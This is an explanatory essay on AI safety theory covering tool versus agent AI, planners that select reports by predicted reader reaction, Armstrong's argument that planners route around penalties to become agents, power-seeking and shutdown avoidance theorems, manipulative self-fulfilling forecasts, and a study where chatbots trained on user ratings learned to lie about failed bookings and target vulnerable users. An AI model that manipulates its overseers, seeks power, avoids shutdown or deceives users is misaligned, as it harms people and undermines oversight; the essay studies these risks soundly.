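Yudkowsky responded that AIXI has nothing readable to print. It predicts its inputs by combining a huge number of possible programs, which might represent the world as atoms, quantum fields or anything else, and its plans are "naked motor outputs". He accepted that someone might build a planner with readable thoughts, but expected it to be hard. Even that planner would have to choose which effects to mention, because every action has too many to list. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't model music as something people value might not mention the loss.

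Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps faces the same problems on a smaller scale. Nobody could make sense of a dump of its calculations, but the route map lets people understand its predictions. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. He added that the winning program in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways to see why it made its recommendations.

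By this point Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were arguing about whether a fixed display could be informative. Yudkowsky's objection about the music is that the display would leave things out, which differs from choosing words for their effect on the reader. Omissions can still do harm, partly because of how Karnofsky wanted people to use the display. If people keep adjusting the program until its plan looks safe, they are themselves selecting plans by how the report strikes a reader. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidate plans would do serious hidden harm, and the display reveals it in 80 of them. People reject those 80, but half of the 20 plans that still look safe are harmful, even though the display exposed most of the harmful ones.

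### What makes a summary good

Armstrong had already argued in *Tools versus agents* that nearly all of the problem lies in the summary. He assumed a superintelligent tool with no objectives except those people give it. If they ask it to prevent human suffering, its best plan will be something like an instruction to run a certain algorithm, fund a laboratory and email a politician, or just a long sequence of commands to type. This is harder to judge than a plan like "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases", and people can only judge it by its summary.

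Armstrong wanted a summary to be reasonably accurate, to leave out irrelevant detail, and not to seduce people into carrying out the plan. He also wanted a hypothetical person outside the universe who saw how the future went to agree with it. Programmers might try a simpler criterion, that people in the future would agree that the summary was good. Armstrong thought that the top plan could then be to kill everyone, with the summary "cure all humans", depending on how the programmers defined agreement. For example, the definition might accept any summary that nobody is left to dispute. The top plan could also be to turn the tool into an agent that rewires people's minds until they agree.

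Defining a good summary without reference to anyone's reaction avoids this problem, but in Armstrong's view the search would then suppress whatever the definition missed, such as human autonomy. People also can't choose a criterion by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what plans the samples summarise. They could train the system on toy problems, but success there wouldn't guarantee accuracy for a plan that changes humanity's whole future. He thought spot checks were the best they could manage.

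A fixed display avoids part of this problem. Armstrong's worst cases arise when a strong search looks for the summary that best satisfies a flawed criterion, because it will tend to find the flaw. A fixed procedure with the same flaw also produces bad summaries, but nothing searches for plans and wordings that exploit it. His point about checking applies to both designs. A driver can test a displayed travel time by making the trip, but people may not discover what was wrong with a plan for the whole species until it is too late to reverse it.

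Armstrong saw one advantage of a tool over an agent. A tool would never propose a plan that began by killing people one by one, because people would become suspicious and stop following it, and the plan would fail. The tool could therefore offer only plans that people wouldn't want to stop, at least until it was too late. He expected these plans to be seductive and to use the tool itself. A more hopeful commenter suggested that needing the operators' acceptance might make the plans more reasonable.

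Both the protection and the danger come from taking into account how people respond. A plan-scorer scores the list of killings as if someone will carry it out in full, so it could rank the list first and print it. The people who read it would then have to refuse to carry it out.

### How many tools the objections cover

Other commenters on Armstrong's piece complained that he had assumed an opaque machine and then attributed intentions to it. One gave the example of a spam filter. The weight it gives each word is hard to interpret, but engineers know how the method works and what to adjust. Another commenter replied that nearly every other method in use was more opaque than the simplest spam filters.

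Opacity makes a tool hard to check, but it doesn't make the tool manipulative. A spam filter may use a calculation that no human can follow, but it labels a message by how likely it is to be spam, without considering how the reader will respond to the label. An ordinary route planner doesn't consider the user's response either. Bur's example and Armstrong's rewired minds therefore show a danger in tools that choose their reports by the predicted response, which a large class of useful software doesn't do. To show that all tools are dangerous, Yudkowsky and Armstrong would have had to show that a powerful planner can't avoid scoring its reports by the predicted response. Neither did, and Yudkowsky said that he wasn't claiming any particular failure was certain.

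Karnofsky could accept their examples and recommend that people build planners that score plans and print them by a fixed procedure, but the hospital might not want one. With a truthful display, such a planner would recommend Plan A, and the managers would turn it down seven times out of ten. It would therefore save 30 hours a week on average, while the report-scorer would save 95. A hospital that judged the two products by hours saved would buy the report-scorer, and its managers would find out about the night shifts after they had adopted the plan.

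## The system as a resource in its own plans

A planner that scores plans and prints its result by a fixed procedure has no reason to hide the night shifts from the hospital's managers. Armstrong's 2014 argument also applies to it, because the argument concerns what the best plan contains, not how the planner describes it.

### Armstrong's argument

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal. The plan has to be realistic and stay within the controller's resources, such as energy, money and social influence. The argument then has four steps:

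1. The best plans use the available resources most effectively.
2. The tool is one of those resources, and a very capable tool is an unusually effective one.
3. For almost any goal, a plan that keeps using the tool therefore beats a plan that uses it once and leaves the rest to people.
4. The plan that uses the tool most fully has it do the work itself, which makes it an agent with that goal.

The last step assumes that a tool that acts would do better than people who follow its printed instructions. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect this in a 2021 discussion of why books of regulations work so badly. Written rules can replace someone who decides on the spot only if they cover every situation, and a complicated world has too many situations to list. A printed plan has the same weakness, which a system avoids if it watches events and plans again each day.

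The winning plan doesn't have to mention agents. Armstrong notes that a complicated plan could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or could have people copy the software into a different design. The plan could also arrange for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which would make them the obedient user discussed earlier.

One commenter objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be an agent. Another replied that the system could just be ranking plans by quality, with "use this piece of software as an agent" at the top. Such a system only has to score plans, which does not meet Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. It would become an agent only if people carried out the top plan.

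### Repairing a city's water pipes

Suppose a city asks an AI planner how to repair the leaks in its water pipes over the next five years. The planner finds three plans and scores each by the percentage of leaks repaired. If the city's engineers work alone, they repair 70 percent. If they ask the planner every morning where to dig, they repair 85 percent. If the planner itself reads the pressure sensors, operates the valves and books the repair crews, 95 percent of the leaks are repaired, so the planner prints this plan.

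The programmers don't like this result, so they subtract 30 points from any plan that uses the planner again after it has printed its answer. The plan in which the engineers work alone now comes first with 70 points, ahead of the other two at 55 and 65. A longer search then finds a fourth plan, in which the engineers hire a firm to write new software that reads the sensors and books the crews, and the city repairs 90 percent of the leaks. This plan loses no points because the penalty applies only to using the planner itself.

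| Plan | Leaks repaired (percent) | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers work alone | 70 | 70 |
| Engineers consult the planner daily | 85 | 55 |
| Planner runs the repairs | 95 | 65 |
| Engineers have equivalent software built | 90 | 90 |

The programmers could extend the penalty to any software that resembles the planner, but they would have to define what counts as resembling it. The city already uses programs to control its pumps and schedule its staff, and a definition that exempts these may also exempt a plan that expands the scheduling program until it does the planner's job. Such a plan scores well because it keeps the planner's abilities without incurring the penalty. A stronger search is more likely to find it simply by scoring more plans, with no special effort to get around the penalty. The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, about the strength of the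 search.

The result also depends on the planner doing the work better than the engineers. If the engineers could repair 94 percent alone, a penalty of 2 points would be enough to keep their plan ranked first. If the planner would repair only 60 percent because it handles valves badly, the best plan would leave it out even with no penalty. Armstrong's claim about "almost any goal" is plausible for the superintelligent tools he had in mind, but a program that ranks repairs well can still manage them badly.

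### What a self-model adds

If the planner's world model includes pipes, crews and money but not the planner, the search can't find the second or third plan. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't part of the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, so she can reason about, change or damage herself.

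Demski and Garrabrant call systems like Alexei "dualistic", and their main example is AIXI, the ideal agent that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky discussed. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI itself, so none of these environments contains it. This leads to what writers on AI call the anvil problem. A robot built on this pattern might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because it always predicts that it will go on receiving observations. Similarly, a dualistic planner might advise the city to save money by cutting power to the building where the planner runs, even though the rest of the plan relies on its advice the next morning.

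The self-model in Armstrong's argument can be simple. The city's planner could have a database entry for a program that runs on a certain server and chooses digging sites better than the engineers do. Even if the planner doesn't identify this program as itself, it can rank plans that use the program above plans that don't.

A more complete self-model can make decisions harder. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and that has access to its own source code. It searches for proofs of what each choice would yield. If it is going to take the five, then "I take the ten" is false, and in logic a false statement implies anything, including "I get nothing". With enough time, a simple version of the program proves that taking the ten yields nothing and takes the five because of this proof, which makes the proved statement true.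 The city's planner avoids most of this difficulty because it compares future uses of a program and doesn't need to predict the choice it is making now.

### Resources and power

A plan can also use the controller's resources to get more of them. The city might repair more leaks if it first raised water bills, bought the firm that supplies its repair crews, and installed a copy of the planner on a second server in case the first failed. In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain "drives", including drives to acquire resources, protect themselves and improve themselves. Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that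 "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), illustrates this for self-preservation.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered sceptics who said that people were projecting human instincts onto machines. Their answer was a mathematical proof that doesn't involve instincts. They describe the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function assigns each state a number, which has the same role as the score in a planner. An optimal policy chooses the actions that collect the most reward. The proof concerns which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

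A small example shows the idea. A system can go to end state A and stay there forever, or it can go to a junction and choose among end states B, C and D. Each state's reward is a separate random draw from the same continuous distribution, which makes the rewards independent and identically distributed. There is no discounting, so only the state where the system ends up matters. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the junction leads to three of them:

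```
P(junction is better) = P(highest reward is at B, C or D) = 3/4
```

If the system cared only about its next state, it would compare A with the junction itself, and the chance would be one half.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average amount of reward an optimal policy can still obtain from it, taken over many possible reward functions:

```
power(s) = (1 - g)/g × average of [V(s) - R(s)]
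```

Here g, between 0 and 1, is the discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count. V(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward of s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the system already occupies that state and can't affect its reward. The factor in front keeps the result finite as g approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

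The general theorem doesn't require the rewards to be independent. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad restates its conditions. One state must offer all the options of another once some states swap labels, and "most" refers to a count over such relabellings. In the example, four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and the junction is better in 18 of them. The conclusion that an action keeping more options open tends to be optimal at any discount rate also requires that the system can't reach the same regions by some other action.

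Shutdown is an end state with no further options, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

The theorem also applies to tools, because a planner that found the best possible plan would print an optimal policy whether or not anyone followed it. However, the theorem is about how many possible reward functions have a given property, so it is less informative about a user's particular request. For the water pipes, asking directly whether more money and crews would repair more leaks is more informative.

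### From the theorem to trained systems

Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies and left the extension to learned policies for later work. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) took up part of that extension in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assumed that a system learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they proved that the system is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. The proof gives little reason to expect the same of a system that learned a collection of habits and no goal.

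Thorstad doubts that counting relabellings is informative even when a system has a goal. A system maximises its own values, not relabelled versions of them, so one that values shutdown most will shut down no matter how many relabellings would favour something else. To predict what trained systems will do, a theorist has to show which goals training tends to produce.

He also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that a system can enter but never leave. If each state is an activity such as counting sheep, and Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that is right, engineers could make systems safe by adding a Dreamland. But if a sensible system would value all these states about equally, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. The junction example has the same problem. If the modeller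 splits state A into five states with independent rewards, the chance that the junction is better falls from 3/4 to 3/8. If all five share one reward, it returns to 3/4.

Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. His example is less reassuring about the city's planner, which scores plans only by how many leaks they repair. It would rank a dishonest plan first if that plan repaired the most leaks, unless the programmers had put honesty in the score or left dishonest plans out of the search.

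*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Thorstad's and the stronger versions of the instrumental convergence thesis. It argues that the thesis contains an important truth, but is likely to predict behaviour better where agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, a chance that a plan for water pipes rarely offers.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on where the danger lies

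In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed whether a planner is safer if it only writes plans for people to read. Ngo thought AI might become much better than people at understanding the world while staying much worse at pursuing goals. Yudkowsky asked what criterion such a planner would use to select the plans people saw. He said that if a superintelligence designed nanomachines, having a person retype the DNA sequences into an email to a laboratory would not be obviously safer than letting the system send them itself.

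Ngo then described a planner that takes a situation, real or hypothetical, and a goal, and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. He thought this differed from a system that tries to achieve goals in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous, but doubted that training would reliably produce one. He also pointed out that people could enter the real world as the situation. He said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing", which is also true of Karnofsky's loop.

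Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes from how hard a plan is to find. He said he could easily write a safe program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but it would be useless. A plan that people couldn't have found themselves requires accurate predictions about many complicated things, and small errors in its aim could be disastrous when people carry it out. Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99 percent of its time on the problem and only 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designed nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

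Both had a point about the water pipes. The plan that scores 95 gives software control of the city's valves, with all the risks that brings, even though the planner has no goal of getting the city to accept it. But the planner also does nothing to get it accepted. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, argued that November that a written plan could cause extinction only if it was too complicated for the people carrying it out to realise where it led. He thought this raised the level of intelligence at which such planners become dangerous, without solving the problem. Yudkowsky didn't consider it a significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough to save the world. They disagreed about plans far beyond human ability, whereas engineers can check a plan for digging up streets.

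### Objections to Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's argument doesn't need self-reflection to be a goal, and the commenter mentioned earlier is right that it isn't one. Another commenter gives the example of a machine with two modules, each useful for a different type of problem. Someone asks it to solve a problem of the first type as cheaply as possible, and it sells the second module on eBay to reduce the cost. The machine has a self-model but no tendency to preserve itself. Its self-model adds the sale to the list of possible plans, and its scoring ranks the sale first. An ordinary route planner could have the same self-model and still print the quickest route, because selling its own parts wouldn't shorten the drive.

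A different objection was that a tool given a task that ends, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping, won't turn itself into an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. A defender of Armstrong's argument answered that a tool can stop after printing a plan that involves people building an agent. Stopping the current program doesn't limit what its hardware and software do later. The objector replied that Google Maps, asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. Someone else pointed out that Google has already narrowed the search to legal routes for ordinary cars that can't fly or ford rivers, and that narrowing it safely is the hard part.

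A short task makes Armstrong's conclusion less likely, because the planner has less to add. Suppose a crew has a 99 percent chance of fixing one burst pipe by Friday. The planner could add at most one percentage point by taking over, and nobody could build equivalent software in time. The five-year repair programme also has an end, but the planner's further involvement adds 25 percentage points.

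The city can also refuse the plan if the display shows accurately that the planner would operate the valves, and the planner has no reason to change its answer. Refusal is harder when the plan doesn't look like a way of creating an agent. Under the fourth plan, the city would commission some software, which cities do all the time. For refusal to protect the city, the score must also assume that people finish every plan they start. Otherwise, a plan with a more reassuring description could rank higher.

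Even with an accurate description of the plan, the city council might well approve it, because the engineers alone would leave 30 percent of the leaks unrepaired and the planner would leave 5 percent.

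## Predictions and advice that change what overseers do

The planner for the water pipes had several plans to choose from. A program that only makes forecasts may also have several correct answers to choose from. Only one probability is correct if the forecast doesn't affect the event, but when people act on the forecast, the event's probability can depend on the number the program announces, and more than one number may be correct.

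Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, though social scientists had argued since at least the 1920s about whether a public forecast could still be correct once people had read it.

### A forecast of a bank's failure

Suppose a newspaper asks a program how likely a bank is to fail this year. If the program announces a probability p, depositors react, and the probability of failure becomes f(p). An answer is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after depositors react to it.

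The newspaper grades the program by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A failure counts as 1 and survival as 0, and a lower score is better. For a self-consistent answer, the expected loss is

```
p × (1 - p)^2 + (1 - p) × p^2 = p(1 - p)
```

Suppose that forecasts of 0.3 and 0.99 are both self-consistent. If the program announces 0.3, most depositors leave their money in the bank. If it announces 0.99, they rush to withdraw it, and the bank almost certainly fails. The program's expected loss is 0.21 if it announces 0.3 and 0.0099 if it announces 0.99. A predictor that takes its own influence into account when minimising its loss therefore announces 0.99.

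Both forecasts are accurate, so nobody could find an error in either one. If depositors never saw the forecast and the probability stayed at 0.3, the expected penalty for announcing 0.99 would be about 0.69. When the forecast can influence depositors, the score that otherwise rewards honesty also rewards causing a bank run. The program is report-scoring, and its report is a single number.

The general formula for the expected loss shows where the incentive comes from:

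```
expected loss = f(p) × (1 - f(p)) + (p - f(p))^2
```

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect forecaster, and it is largest when the probability is one half. The second term is the error in the forecast. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the error, but one that can influence the outcome can also reduce the uncertainty by making the outcome more predictable.

### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

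Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (October 2019) is about this problem. Its characters argue about how a machine that learns to forecast almost anything will behave.

An intern points out that there may be several self-consistent predictions and that the machine will somehow have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the machine learns by adjusting its outputs towards what happened, rather than searching for the output with the best result. This process might settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy, or it might keep cycling through different predictions. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders earn money by correcting the current forecast but can also profit by secretly causing an event that nobody expected. An engineer suggests that the machine might maximise prediction error.

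Demski did not endorse any of these views, and he meant the ending to suggest that none of the characters was right. The intern's argument assumes that the machine compares announcements by their expected loss, and ordinary training may or may not produce such a machine.

The machine may not need a detailed picture of itself, either. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considered a version whose world model includes the Predict-O-Matic as just another object. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that a belief in "superpredictors" could be enough for self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a program might learn that whatever a certain famous forecaster announces tends to happen and, like the city's planner, use this pattern without recognising that the forecaster is itself.

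### The best-scoring forecast can be wrong

The program that announced 0.99 was accurate, but Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, in general, a forecaster whose forecasts affect the outcome will not always be accurate. A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both strictly proper.

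They also use a newspaper's forecast of a bank run as an example, with this reaction:

```
f(p) = p - 1.5 × (p - 0.1) × (p - 0.6) × (p - 0.9)
```

The self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. None of them has the lowest Brier loss.

| Announced probability of a run | Probability after the announcement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
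| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The program scores best by announcing that a run is certain, although the true probability after that announcement is 94.6 percent. The exaggeration introduces a small error, but it raises the score by making the outcome more predictable.

This can happen even if there is only one self-consistent answer. Suppose that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so that each percentage point the program announces adds half a point to the real probability. Only 0.6 is self-consistent, and its expected loss is 0.24. If the program announces 1, the probability rises to 0.8 and the expected loss falls to 0.2.

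Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule always avoids the problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they can construct a reaction to the prediction that makes that probability the only self-consistent report, even though another report scores better. If the reaction is instead drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring report other than 0 or 1 is almost never self-consistent. Alan Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had already shown, in a narrower model, that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

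With two outcomes and the Brier score, the bound proved by Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the announced probability can be wrong by at most half the strength of the forecast's influence on the real probability. If changing the announced probability by one percentage point changes the real probability by a fifth of a point, the error is at most ten percentage points.

They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 1,000 randomly generated linear reactions, and 948 of the runs finished in time. The average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, and a quarter of the runs had a distance above 0.138. Because the reactions were random, we can't infer from the simulation how wrong forecasts about real banks would be.

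With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But such a rule must punish mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in general. Even the two-outcome rule leaves the predictor with a preference for either the highest or lowest self-consistent answer.

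A different procedure removes that preference. The program treats the outcome's current probability as fixed, finds the most accurate forecast for it, announces the result, and repeats this after people have reacted. In the bank example, a first announcement of 0.5 makes the probability 0.476. Announcing 0.476 lowers it again, and the forecasts approach 0.1. If the first announcement is 0.7, they approach 0.9. The program doesn't favour either answer, but whether there is a bank run depends on its first announcement.

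### Reporting a set that a rule has fixed

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026), Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, argues that people consult an oracle because they want the answer to affect what they do. He thinks the danger lies in letting the oracle choose among several self-consistent answers, since a capable system could use that freedom to favour particular outcomes. He wants to remove that choice while preserving the oracle's influence.

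His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number come true, so an oracle that picks one of them is deciding something about her company that she never asked it to decide. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead. Call the set C, and let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces it. The set must satisfy

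```
C = { f(C') : C' is a subset of C }
```

Readers may narrow the answer down to any part of C and act as though the oracle had announced only that part. C satisfies the equation if it contains exactly the probabilities that readers could bring about this way. Several sets may satisfy the equation, and the oracle reports the smallest, which is contained in all the others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that this set exists.

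To find this set, the oracle starts with the probability if it gives no answer, adds the probabilities that would result from announcing each subset of the current set, and repeats. The calculation becomes much simpler if answers must be ranges, if announcing a higher number never lowers the probability, and if announcing a range never produces a probability outside those that announcing its individual numbers would produce. The range then runs from the no-answer probability to the self-consistent answer that repeated announcements would approach from there.

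Under these assumptions, if the probability of a run on Oesterheld's bank without any forecast is 0.3, the oracle reports a range of 0.1 to 0.3. If that probability is 0.7, the oracle reports 0.7 to 0.9. The rule gives the oracle no choice about what to report, but publishing the second range could still help cause a run.

In the startup example, Heitzig assumes that an ambiguous answer unsettles the founder and pulls the probability of success towards 0.4, its value without an answer. The smallest set then covers 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few isolated points up to 0.40, and leaves out the two optimistic answers. Another version, which must include every self-consistent number, covers 0.10 to 0.90. If the oracle announces that whole range, the probability of success is about 0.41, but the founder learns very little from such a wide range. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so the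 designers have to decide.

The proposal resembles Karnofsky's fixed display, but a fixed procedure chooses the answer as well as the wording. Heitzig suggests having a neural network predict how people would react to each possible report, while a separate search applies the rule. The network's training must then reward only accurate predictions, with no feedback through the search's choice of answer. He has no experiments yet. An obvious difficulty is that people react only to the report the oracle publishes, so the network must estimate their reactions to all the others without ever seeing them.

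### Forecasts for each possible decision

Some questions have no self-consistent answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Officials order social distancing if a forecast puts the probability of many infections above one half, and distancing always keeps infections low. A forecast above one half is wrong because there will be few infections, and a lower one is wrong because without distancing there will be many.

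The difficulty disappears if the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each decision, such as many infections without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts are true whatever the officials do. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. That condition is harder to satisfy for a bank run. A central bank could ask for one forecast with a deposit guarantee and one without, but nervous depositors might react to either forecast.

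Even when the condition holds, the forecaster can influence which decision people make, a problem Othman and Sandholm described in 2010. Suppose a manager wants to run whichever project is more likely to succeed. Project A would succeed with probability 0.5 and Project B with probability 0.25. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the manager picks A, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it instead reports 0.2 for A, the manager picks B, and the honest forecast for B has an expected loss of only 0.1875. The manager never runs A, so the false forecast is never tested.

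Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules generally don't ensure correct forecasts when forecasts have influence, even if the condition holds. One of their fixes ties the forecaster's score to how well things turn out for the decision maker. The other scores an estimate of the distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. This removes the reward for predictable outcomes, because a correct forecast has distance zero however uncertain the outcome is. But an unbiased estimate of squared error needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, and a given project succeeds or fails only once.

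### Two predictors in competition

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) solves the manager's problem by asking two or more predictors for forecasts. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. If the manager chooses a project that is easier to predict, everyone's accuracy improves and no predictor gains an advantage over the others.

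In Hudson's main version, the manager believes the most favourable forecast for each project. If both predictors falsely give Project A a 0.2 chance, the manager picks B, both are equally accurate, and each scores zero. But this agreement to lie is unstable, because either predictor could do better by telling the truth about A. The manager would then pick A, and the honest predictor would have an expected loss of 0.25, compared with its rival's 0.34.

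Hudson proved that when no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the manager picks the best project and every predictor reports honestly about it. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Their forecasts may still be wrong for projects the manager doesn't choose, although large errors would give a rival a chance to gain. Hudson also proved that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can give this guarantee, so developers are unlikely to get the same incentives by accident.

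The guarantee can fail if the predictors have different information. Suppose the manager averages the two forecasts for each project, a rule that Hudson shows is also safe when both predictors have the true probabilities. Here, only one predictor has them (0.5 for A and 0.25 for B), and the uninformed one always forecasts 0.5. If the informed predictor reports honestly, A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.375, so the manager picks A and the two predictors tie. If it reports 0.2 for A instead, A's average falls to 0.35, the manager picks B, and the informed predictor beats the other by 0.0625.

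The list of decisions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify what to order, so a predictor could still steer the professor towards a cheap meal by forecasting a disappointing lunch. More detailed options make the list much longer, but Hudson shows that the search can repeatedly halve the list, so a thousand options need only about ten comparisons.

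Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker usually chose actions with high expected utility. Training deliberately rewarded the predictor for influencing that choice. Without a countermeasure, the predictor became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, while the decision maker's utility levelled off. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy improved and utility kept rising.

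In another experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Training two different predictions from the same model against each other reduced the manipulation faster, and by more, than removing the reward for influence. Hudson suspects this is because the decision maker tried a wider range of actions. The results support the theory, but the only way to respond to a forecast in the simulation was to choose one of eight listed actions.

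### Training chatbots on their users' approval

An adviser usually gives more than a probability, and the person who receives the advice often decides whether it was good. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a language model on that judgement. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already received safety training. Simulated users talked with the model and gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round of conversations, training made answers like the best-rated ones more likely and answers like the worst-rated ones less likely.

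Other language models played the users. The conversations came from 128,000 starting situations of four kinds:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked answers that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
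- In conversations about a risky choice, users gave better ratings later if they had made the harmful choice and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion it could infer from the question.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

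Most people seeking therapy would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only some users rewarded it. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't say that the users who rewarded it were gullible.

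This targeting makes the problem hard to notice. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In the version with 2 percent receptive users, the difference between them disappeared. Adding conventional safety examples improved the test scores but did little to fix the problem, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data.

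Williams and colleagues also had another language model filter out harmful conversations before each round of training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying to avoid bad ratings, but the chatbot learned another way to avoid them that was harder to recognise. It discouraged users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

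Williams and colleagues show that a small group of users can teach a model to treat them differently, even if everyone else gives sensible feedback. They wrote the feedback rules themselves, so their experiments don't measure how many real users would reward harmful advice. They also describe the setup for risky choices as unrealistic.

A much milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that several changes together had weakened the signal that previously kept sycophancy in check. It did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users.

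### Did the chatbot need a model of the user?

The chatbot had to detect something about its users, since it gave different advice to receptive and non-receptive ones. But it didn't need an explicit model of how each user would rate each possible answer. A learned habit such as "encourage people who sound dependent" would produce the same behaviour. The simulated users' ratings determined which habits became stronger during training, so the comparison between answers could take place in the training process rather than inside the chatbot.

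The rating-seeking route planner, by contrast, makes that comparison every time it runs. If its world model showed that drivers now punished misleading times, it would change its display immediately. A chatbot with a fixed habit of encouraging dependent users would keep doing so after they started to dislike it, until someone retrained the chatbot.

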